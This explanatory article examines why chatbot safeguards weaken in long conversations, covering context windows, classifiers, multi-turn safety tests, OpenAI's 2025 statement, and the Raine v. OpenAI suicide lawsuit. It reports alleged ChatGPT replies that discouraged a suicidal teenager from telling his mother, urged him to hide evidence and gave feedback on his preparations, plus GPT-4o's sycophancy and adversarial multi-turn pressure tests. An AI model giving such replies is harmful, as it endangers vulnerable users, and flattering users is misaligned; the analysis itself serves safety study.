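# How chatbot safeguards weaken over long conversations

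## How chatbots read a long conversation and where safety checks act

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes its replies a fragment at a time. Because people ask chatbots about subjects such as illness, violence and suicide, the companies build in safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to answer people at risk with care, and they run other software that checks what both the user and the chatbot write. These safeguards work best when the danger is plain in a single message, and can work less well when the same danger comes up hundreds of messages later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long interactions. The problem most affects people who have long conversations with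 a chatbot about their own distress, who are also the people a bad reply can harm most.

### From message to reply

A language model keeps nothing between replies. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". The application makes the conversation seem continuous by resending all the earlier messages, both the user's and the model's, with the new one at the end. The model processes the whole transcript again each time it replies. Each message, from the user or the chatbot, is one turn, though some developers, including Anthropic, count a message and its reply as a single turn.

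The model's own replies therefore become part of its input. A poor answer at turn 40 is still in the transcript at turn 42, and the model processes it in the same way as the rest of the text.

The context window is the text a model can read at once when it writes its next reply. Developers measure it in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's current leading models, which must hold the developer's instructions, every message, any images and the reply. OpenAI lists 128,000 tokens for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Even the smaller window holds roughly 95,000 words, enough for several hundred messages of ordinary length, so a model can fail late in a conversation while the user's first warning is still inside the window.

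When a conversation outgrows the context window, the chat application may drop the oldest messages or compress the early part into a shorter substitute, a step developers call compaction. In OpenAI's version for developers, the substitute is an encrypted item that people cannot read. Something a user disclosed on the first day may therefore disappear or survive only in condensed form. The model may also fail to use messages that are still in the window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot.

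A new chat starts with an empty transcript. The model gets information from older chats only through a memory feature, which adds notes about the user to the text the model reads. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, mostly saved what users told it to save. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that takes notes from past chats without being asked, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 system that grew out of it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT does not remember every detail. OpenAI judges the feature by whether it carries forward useful facts, follows preferences and stays up to date. A system can meet these criteria, keeping notes on a user's camera and diet, and still omit that the user was in despair last month.

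### Where the safeguards sit

Safety training happens before users talk to the model. In a post on how Claude handles suicide and self-harm, Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for appropriate ones, as judged from human feedback and the company's own account of how Claude should behave. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. This kind of training changes how the model tends to respond to whatever is in its context window, rather than adding a separate checkpoint. Safety training therefore applies to the whole visible conversation, but that conversation can also affect how well the training works.

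Before the user's first message, the model reads the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use one at the start of every conversation, and it includes guidance on sensitive subjects. The system prompt shares the context window with the transcript. Its length stays roughly the same while the transcript grows, so it makes up much of the text in a short exchange but very little in a long one.

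Classifiers are separate models that read text or images and score how likely the content is to fall into a category such as self-harm. The moderation model that OpenAI offers to outside developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Three of them concern self-harm: content that depicts or encourages it, statements of intent, and instructions. The model can score the user's input and the chatbot's output separately. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than block content automatically, because the model can flag even a careful refusal that discusses the harmful subject.

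The scores are also imperfect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.826 for statements of self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The measure rewards finding true cases without false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Scores for individual messages are a prominent part of the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI after his suicide.

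What happens after a high score depends on the product. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the safety training, but it acknowledged in 2025 that it had failed to block some, usually because the classifier underestimated their severity. On Claude.ai, a classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers a banner listing helplines. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company can take stronger measures against other kinds of misuse, by adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the model from responding.

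How much of the conversation a classifier reads also varies. OpenAI's moderation model can score a single message on its own. Anthropic describes its self-harm classifier as scanning the content of active conversations. Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard for others to use. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains a conversation and an instruction to assess the safety of only the last message, though earlier messages can inform that assessment.

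Human reviewers see more context than other safety checks do, but they review the fewest conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained staff then examine the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. For self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. A small team reviews each case before any alert goes out, aiming to finish in under an hour. In both procedures, people review a conversation only after software has flagged it, so dangers that the software misses do not reach them this way.

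### Judging a message and tracking a situation

Message-level classification sorts the latest message, taken alone, into a policy category. If the category is forbidden, the system refuses, blocks or shows a helpline; otherwise, the conversation continues. The method takes little compute, is easy to audit, and catches explicit requests.

A filter that reads each message alone does badly when a message's meaning depends on earlier ones. For example, a user might mention having written farewell letters and, eighty turns later, ask for help wording an advertisement to find their dog a new home. No policy forbids the second message, and nothing in it alone would lead a classifier to flag it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this kind of failure. It occurs when the risk score for each exchange, computed from that exchange alone, stays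 below the filter's threshold for stepping in, but the conversation as a whole violates the policy and a score that took account of the history would have crossed its own threshold. The paper's examples include a user who splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and a conversation that drifts gradually from routine help towards a prohibited aim, but the definition does not depend on anyone's intent. Most external safety filters still concentrate on a single prompt, a single response or one pair of them, according to *SaplingGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting adolescents who use chatbots.

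Situation tracking means keeping a running record of the user's circumstances and risk, and using it to interpret each new message. In the example, the record would include the letters, which would change what counts as a good answer to the question about the dog. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the same reason for the company's recent changes, saying that a request that looks ordinary may mean something very different when read alongside earlier signs of distress.

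A model that rereads the whole transcript has the information it needs to track how the situation develops, at least until the conversation exceeds its context window. But it may still treat the latest message much as a single-message filter would, unless training or an added component makes it connect turn 3 with turn 83.

### More exposure or real erosion

Developers have mostly checked safety with single-turn tests, in which they send one message and grade the reply. In multi-turn tests, they grade one or more replies within a longer conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% and 86%. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores reflects more than length, because the multi-turn test also covers subtler behavior,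 such as whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

There is a further difficulty in saying that safeguards "weaken" over a long conversation, because the word can describe two different things. Take a model whose every reply has the same small chance p of being unsafe, at the start of a conversation and at the end. The chance that one reply is safe is 1 − p. If failures are independent, the chance that n replies are all safe is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

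1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1% and n at 100, this comes to about 63%. With p at 0.1%, it is about 10% after 100 replies and 63% after 1,000. The risk rises in these cases because the user sees more replies, not because the model has deteriorated. A hundred separate chats of one reply each would carry the same total risk as one chat of 100 replies.

Erosion, in the strict sense, means that p rises as the conversation goes on. The hundredth reply is then more dangerous than the first, and starting a new chat would lower the risk, which it would not do if p were constant. The remedy for accumulated exposure is a lower failure rate on every reply, whereas erosion needs a remedy tied to the conversation's length, such as restoring the model's instructions partway through or tightening the checks as the number of turns grows.

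The number of conversations that went wrong doesn't show whether the chance of failure per reply rises during a conversation or stays constant. If that chance rises in a straight line from 0.02% at the first reply to 2% at the hundredth, the chance of at least one failure is about 64%, almost exactly what a constant 1% produces. Distinguishing the two requires the failure rate at each position in the conversation.

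Independence is a strong assumption as well. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that doesn't require it. If the chance of failure at each turn, given no earlier failure, is at least p, then the chance of some failure within n turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n. That condition fails when the risk is concentrated in a few conversations. Suppose one conversation in ten has a failure rate of 10% per reply and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 replies only about 10% of conversations have gone wrong, not the 63% that the formula gives for p = 1%.

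*TAF-MED* (2026) found this clustering in a test of 4,000 three-reply conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves medically. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first reply, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If failures at those rates were independent, 87% of the conversations would have had at least one unsafe reply, but 71.6% did. The whole-conversation figure also doesn't show that the rate fell between the second reply and the third. The follow-up messages asked for different things, so the jump at the second reply may be due as much to their content as to the number of turns.

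The risk per step can even drop steeply, as it did in a task unrelated to safety. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave models up to twenty chances to take a small reward at once or hold out for a larger one. About 6% took the small reward at the first chance. If that rate had stayed constant, more than two thirds would have given in by the end, but fewer than one in five did. They track the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a given step after holding out until then. Erosion would raise the hazard.

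A chatbot may fail more often later in a conversation because the user has become more persuasive or the requests have become harder. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tried to separate these possibilities. They had a second copy of each tested model play a user who kept pressing for something harmful, and used a classifier to label the messages on both sides. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, on a request for specialised medical advice, the share of safe replies fell from 90% at the first reply to 46% at turn 11 and 28% at turn 101. Over the longer conversations, the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly mild, while the replies kept getting less safe. Exposure alone, or cruder pressure from the user, can't easily explain this pattern. The result is weaker evidence against subtler pressure,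 because a message that the classifier labels safe can still pursue the original aim indirectly.

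## OpenAI's August 2025 statement that safeguards can degrade

OpenAI had already said in 2025 that its safeguards can erode, though it published no measurements. On 26 August that year, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a post on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The post doesn't name the Raines. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to share it then.

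### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that it had "learned over time" that they can be less reliable in long ones. As an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the claim in nearly the same words a day later, in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

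OpenAI also implied that a warning sign in one chat might not affect the next. It was researching ways for the model to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. Without a memory feature, nothing from the first chat reaches the second. In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes that carry forward earlier warning signs.

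OpenAI also admitted in the post that classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a piece of content was and failed to block it, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. This failure isn't specific to long conversations, since it can happen at the first reply. A lower threshold would catch content that had scored slightly too low, but would also cause more false alarms. It would do little about a message such as the advertisement for the dog's new home.

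For users who planned to harm others, OpenAI described a team of human reviewers who could ban accounts and, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. The post described no such team for self-harm, and OpenAI said it was not referring those cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Going by the post, a person at risk of suicide depended mainly on the model and the classifiers, and OpenAI acknowledged that both could fail.

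If a growing transcript weakens the effect of safety training, starting a new chat may help, but it also removes the user's earlier disclosure from the text the model processes. Someone who opens a new chat the next day may get a model that is responding at its best but has no information that they are in danger. The model still has that information in the old chat, but it may use it less well.

### What the wording establishes

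OpenAI didn't say how often safeguards fail or how long a conversation runs before they start to weaken. Its phrase "many messages over a long period of time" could mean fifty messages in an evening or thousands over several months. The post's only figure for model behaviour is that GPT-5, released that month, had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. OpenAI didn't break that figure down by conversation length, so it doesn't show whether the improvement held late in a conversation.

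The post doesn't date the discovery either. OpenAI could have "learned over time" before it released GPT-4o in May 2024, or in the weeks before it published the post.

OpenAI didn't explain what causes the decline, although the heading of this part of the post includes the word "why". Training sets a model's internal parameters before anyone chats with it, and a conversation doesn't alter them. But how strongly the training shapes each reply can change as the transcript grows. This might happen for several reasons, which call for different fixes: the developer's instructions make up a shrinking share of the text, the model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies, or the user has gradually changed the subject or tone.

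OpenAI's sentence about degrading claims that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Its hotline example is weaker evidence of this, because a model that never deteriorates could produce the same pattern. If each reply to a person in crisis has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, wherever it comes in the conversation, and failures are independent, then the chance of at least one unsafe answer over 300 replies is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. Most users would see a proper referral first and a bad answer eventually, which is the sequence OpenAI described. "Less reliable in long interactions" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that later replies are more likely to be unsafe or only that a longer conversation includes more replies that could fail.

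OpenAI's statement is still some evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations. The company can examine far more ChatGPT conversations than any outsider, and it had little to gain from disclosing a weakness on the day a family sued it. But it wrote only that safeguards "may degrade". Without the failure rate at each point in a conversation, outsiders can't tell how large the effect was, or whether OpenAI had accounted for longer conversations simply giving safeguards more chances to fail.

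### The statement in court

The Raines' lawyers later amended their complaint to include the post. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025), they quote the passage on long conversations and call it an admission. They allege that OpenAI knew its guardrails break down and had learned this either in testing before GPT-4o's release or in the months after. They also allege that the flaw affects ordinary use, that OpenAI hid it from customers and regulators while researching a fix, and that it deliberately kept the product on the market.

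The post only partly supports the allegation that OpenAI knew of the problem. It shows that the company knew before 26 August 2025, but for the claims that OpenAI failed to warn its users, the more important date is 11 April 2025, when Adam died. Neither the post nor the plaintiffs' either-or argument establishes what the company knew by then.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs say OpenAI acknowledged that multi-turn conversations are how people actually use ChatGPT. This goes further than the post, in which OpenAI called short exchanges "common". The plaintiffs also treat "multi-turn" and "long" as the same thing, although a short conversation of three replies is also multi-turn. Their wording is closer to how they describe the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's published account of how it tested that model.

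The plaintiffs also point to the timing, arguing that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after the lawsuit had shown that it probably tested GPT-4o with single messages. OpenAI published the post on the day of the suit, which fits both that argument and its own explanation that recent cases had prompted the post. But some of the evidence was public before OpenAI stated the problem plainly. The system card had come out nineteen days earlier, on 7 August, and by the plaintiffs' own account it showed GPT-4o scoring much lower on multi-turn tests than on single-turn ones.

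The admission is also in tension with the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". The plaintiffs blame OpenAI's written guidelines, in which the company instructed the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when users raised mental health. If those guidelines produced the harmful replies, the model could have given them in a conversation of any length, even if its safeguards had not weakened. The plaintiffs can argue both that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking and that its safeguards weakened as they talked, but the August statement is evidence only for the second claim.

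OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It argued that the full chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers also said that he had broken the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety. OpenAI said in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. That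 statement doesn't mention the August wording.

The number of referrals doesn't rebut the claim that safeguards degrade, because OpenAI's own example of degradation begins with a correct referral. The order of the replies matters more, including what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals and after the last one. The argument that Adam disguised his intent attributes unsafe replies to the user's conduct instead. Its strength depends on what he had already written in the same chat, since a system that weighed an earlier statement of intent would be harder to mislead with a later cover story.

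### What OpenAI had said earlier

OpenAI had discussed a related problem in the spring of 2025, after an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions and had not fully considered how their interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

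OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

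This is a different problem from the one OpenAI described in August. A mistake in training affects a model from its first reply, so it can raise the failure rate throughout a conversation without making the rate climb as the conversation goes on. "Over time" here referred to OpenAI optimising for users' immediate approval instead of their longer-term satisfaction. The update also cannot explain what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, who died two weeks before its release, though his parents allege that earlier versions of GPT-4o were already sycophantic by design.

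The May account reveals more about testing. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. So by early May, OpenAI knew its checks could miss harms that build up through repeated use.

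OpenAI had another reason to look at long sessions. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study that OpenAI conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in March 2025. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may also turn to chatbots more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in marathon sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months.

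OpenAI introduced the break reminders on 4 August with *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it also acknowledged that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI didn't acknowledge safety problems until they sued is therefore too broad. But none of these earlier posts mentions safeguards weakening as a conversation gets longer.

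### Other developers in 2025

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, had made a similar point to The New York Times about two weeks before OpenAI's post. She said that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have become absurd and to correct course. The article, excerpted in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), follows Allan Brooks, who came to believe over three weeks with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Google's chatbot Gemini recognised the delusion when it received the whole scenario in a first message. The comparison suggests that the accumulated conversation mattered, but it can't show how much because it also involves two different models.

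Anthropic acknowledges the problem more directly in its models' system prompts. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both 2025 models, include the sentence "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." Anthropic also tells the models there that it may add reminders, inside a labelled block, to the end of the user's message. This remedy suits erosion because it places the instructions next to the point where the model starts writing, instead of thousands of words back. The prompts don't state how long a conversation must be before the reminders appear.

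The reminders arrive inside the user's message, so a user could forge one. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* therefore tells the model to be wary of labelled text that pushes it against its values, and states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen the model's restrictions. The version of 24 November 2025 keeps the warning that Claude may forget, which Anthropic replaced in the version of 18 January 2026 with a statement that the reminder exists to help Claude remember its instructions.

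Anthropic's sentence is about instructions in the context window, whereas OpenAI's is about safety training. In its post on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic wrote more neutrally that a model's behaviour "sometimes evolves" as the user shares more context. The post offers a possible cause when it explains prefilling, a test in which a model has to continue an existing conversation. The model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving.

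Google and Meta appear to have said nothing comparable in 2025. Asked about the Brooks case, a Google spokesman pointed to a page warning that chatbots sometimes put plausible text ahead of accuracy, a problem unrelated to conversation length. Google later made Gemini's offer of professional help, once triggered, stay visible for the rest of the conversation, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. That display doesn't depend on how well the model behaves later in the conversation. Under Meta's August 2025 changes, its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers and direct them to professional help, as The Decoder reported in *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). A spokesperson admitted that Meta's previous guidelines had been inadequate.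 These topic restrictions don't address a danger that emerges gradually from messages on other subjects.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, raised a different concern in October 2025 when it announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The company said regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If the concern is right, months of conversation could harm a teenager even when safeguards do not erode and no reply is unsafe, and a test that counts unsafe replies would not detect the harm.

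## Raine v. OpenAI: what the message scores recorded

The Raines' lawsuit includes a moderation model's scores for the messages and images in one teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, while OpenAI's August 2025 post gives no figures. The scores and the excerpts around them come from the plaintiffs and remain allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

### From homework help to crisis

According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. He also asked about universities, medical careers and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he began writing about loneliness, numbness and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. In the passage the plaintiffs quote, ChatGPT told him he was not alone and that many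 people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch", but did not refer him to help.

The plaintiffs allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was answering questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. In March Adam asked whether it considered him suicidal, and it replied that what he described was suicidal ideation. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four suicide attempts and sent photographs of injuries. ChatGPT responded with sympathy and some medical advice, and continued the conversation. When he considered confiding in his mother, ChatGPT said it was "wise" to avoid doing so for now. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep that evidence out of sight.

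Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT offered to help Adam Raine write a farewell letter to his parents in his last days. The complaint dates this exchange to five days before his death in one place and to the day before in another. In the early hours of 11 April 2025, he sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations and made their purpose clear. ChatGPT answered "I know what you're asking", and the plaintiffs say it gave him technical feedback. He died within hours, aged 16.

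Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. In his final weeks he sent more than 300 messages in a single day, and he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged over 650 a day. The plaintiffs don't say how these messages were spread across separate chats, so the length of any one conversation is unknown. But the memory feature was on, and in the final exchange ChatGPT mentioned a date for his suicide that he had named earlier, so at least part of what he had disclosed was in the model's input.

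Adam's parents sued on 26 August 2025. Their original *Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require the plaintiffs to show that OpenAI was careless. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets the estate sue for harm Adam suffered before he died.

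The amended complaint of 22 October lists the same seven claims but alleges a different kind of fault. The parents first accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. They allege that the company brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In the amended complaint, they also allege that OpenAI twice deliberately removed protections for suicidal users. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, describes this as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

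### Live scores or a later analysis

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The photograph from the last night scored 0%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

These scores rate how well content fits the self-harm category, not how likely the person is to die or how harmful a reply is. Edelson PC also doesn't say how many of the 377 messages Adam wrote and how many came from ChatGPT. In a separate count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. That comparison is hard to interpret because messages that give a suicide helpline also mention suicide, so the count combines the referrals OpenAI relies on with the replies the family objects to.

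It is unclear whether OpenAI produced these scores while Adam was chatting or someone calculated them afterwards. The plaintiffs' wording suggests live scoring, since they write that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations "in real-time" and that the moderation technology analysed every message and image.

Other details make it seem more likely that at least the numerical scores came from a later analysis, though nothing public appears to settle the matter. The plaintiffs attribute the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which OpenAI offers to outside developers. Anyone with a transcript can run it through the API, and Adam's parents had found his chats by searching his devices. The complaint cites no internal log of scores, and it describes OpenAI's internal reports only "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a party suspects but can't yet document.

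If the messages were scored as they were sent, OpenAI's software recorded rising danger for months and nobody acted on it. If they were scored later, the scores show what an OpenAI tool could have detected, but not what information the company had at the time. Later scores might also differ from those ChatGPT's own filters would have given, since OpenAI updates its moderation models and may use different ones inside its products.

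The same uncertainty also applies to the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's technology could examine whole conversations for patterns such as isolation, farewells and planning. They cite no source for this capability. They write that the analysis "would have revealed" warning signs, which implies that OpenAI didn't run it on Adam's chats.

The complaint cites OpenAI's documentation, which claims that the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy also counts every harmless message that a classifier correctly ignores. If two messages in a thousand concern self-harm, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate. Readers can therefore infer little from the figure about how many of Adam's messages the tool should have caught.

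### What a threshold catches and what a count adds

Whatever the origin of these figures, the number of messages a system acts on depends heavily on its threshold. A system that stepped in only when a single message scored above 90% would have acted on 23 of the 377 flagged messages, or 6%. With a threshold of 50%, it would have acted on 181, or 48%. The other 196 scored 50% or less, so the flagging rule used an even lower threshold.

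A 90% threshold would still have given the system up to 23 occasions to respond. But a filter that assesses each message separately doesn't take earlier alerts into account, so it would show the same helpline each time and then return to normal. Edelson PC doesn't match the scores to individual messages or give the date of the first message to score above 90%, so it's unclear how early such a filter would have acted or whether it would have flagged Adam's plainest statements of intent.

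Companies have a reason to set thresholds high. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT in August 2025. If each sent 50 messages a week and a filter wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, the filter would raise 3.5 million false alarms a week. Human reviewers couldn't examine them all. Showing a helpline banner by mistake does little harm compared with calling someone's parents by mistake.

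Counting flags per person reduces this problem. With the same error rate, someone who sends 300 harmless messages a day would get a false flag about once every five weeks. Twenty in one week would almost never happen by chance, but they could still have an innocent cause, because false flags aren't independent. A novelist writing about a suicide might trigger dozens. A reviewer can use the weekly count to choose which conversations to read, then read them to find out whether there is an innocent explanation.

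The alleged rise also suggests that a weekly count could have drawn attention early. If flags had climbed steadily from two or three a week at the start of December to 20 in the week Adam died, a rule that sent accounts for review at ten flags a week would have triggered a review in late January, more than ten weeks before his death. The actual rise must have been different, because a steady climb would add up to only about 210 flags, not 377. Some weeks must have had many more than 20 flags, or many of the flags must date from before December. The complaint doesn't include the weekly totals that would show which.

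The number of flagged messages can also rise simply because someone writes more. The plaintiffs' summary says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, roughly the same proportional increase as in weekly flags. On those numbers, the share of messages that the classifier flagged might hardly have changed. Yet *News Alert* also reports that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. At 300 chats a day, 17% is more than 350 a week, far above the alleged number of flags. The plaintiffs must be using two different measures, and they don't explain how they defined self-harm language. Whether the share rose matters for a claim that the content of the conversations was getting darker, but it would have mattered little to someone deciding whether Adam needed help, because both the number of alarming messages and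 the time he spent on ChatGPT were rising.

### Why the last photograph could score zero

The last photograph may have scored 0% because the classifier malfunctioned, or because it received only the image. As the plaintiffs describe it, the photograph showed objects and no injured person, so it may have fit none of the classifier's three self-harm categories. It was alarming because of who had sent it and what he had written before.

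A hypothetical calculation shows how much that history can change what the same image implies about risk. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is in immediate danger on a given day, and that a person in danger is 500 times as likely as anyone else to send a photograph like this. If a stranger sends it, the chance that they are in danger is about 0.5%. Now suppose the sender has reported four suicide attempts in the past three weeks, and that this alone puts the chance of immediate danger at one in 50. The same photograph raises it to about 91%. The image is equally strong evidence in both cases, but situation tracking starts from a much higher estimate of the risk in the second.

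Better detection would not have been enough, though, because a running record of risk helps only if the system changes its responses accordingly. The photograph came with written questions, and ChatGPT's replies, as the plaintiffs quote them, show that the model had connected it with suicide. An image filter may have failed because it lacked the conversation history, but the model had enough of that history to mention the date Adam had set and still gave an answer that OpenAI's rules forbade.

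The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI already had the means to respond, because ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books and refused to make an image of a public figure when Adam asked for one. These examples show that OpenAI can block a category of request when it chooses to, but such requests are easy to recognise from a single message. Refusing to discuss suicide methods would have been similarly simple when Adam asked outright, while recognising the danger in months of conversation would have required more than classifying messages one at a time.

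### The Model Spec changes of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Since October 2025, the Raines have mainly argued that OpenAI used this document to weaken its suicide safeguards, first in May 2024 and again in February 2025. The published texts support part of that argument.

The plaintiffs start from OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, which called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when users requested inappropriate content, including self-harm. Edelson PC interprets this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. But the page it reproduces defines self-harm more narrowly, as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. That definition covers many of Adam's later questions, but it doesn't clearly cover a message saying that life feels meaningless. OpenAI also says it began supportive-language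 training in early 2023, more than a year before the plaintiffs say refusal ended.

The first Model Spec, dated 8 May 2024, told the assistant to give users who raised mental health topics space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where applicable. It also said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". The plaintiffs are right that this differs from a refusal rule and that it came five days before GPT-4o's launch. They infer that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but the text doesn't give that motive. OpenAI may equally have worried that a bare refusal would abandon someone who had just asked for help.

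The clinicians whom the plaintiffs cite also recommend more than a refusal. In an open letter of September 2025, they proposed that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human, that it can't provide the support the person needs, and that the person should contact someone they trust or a crisis line. This response would end ChatGPT's role as a confidant, which the May 2024 text did not do.

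The revision of 12 February 2025 is less clearly a removal. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved them to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". The February list they reproduce does omit self-harm. But they show no list from May 2024 that included it, and by their own account OpenAI had already dropped the refusal rule by then.

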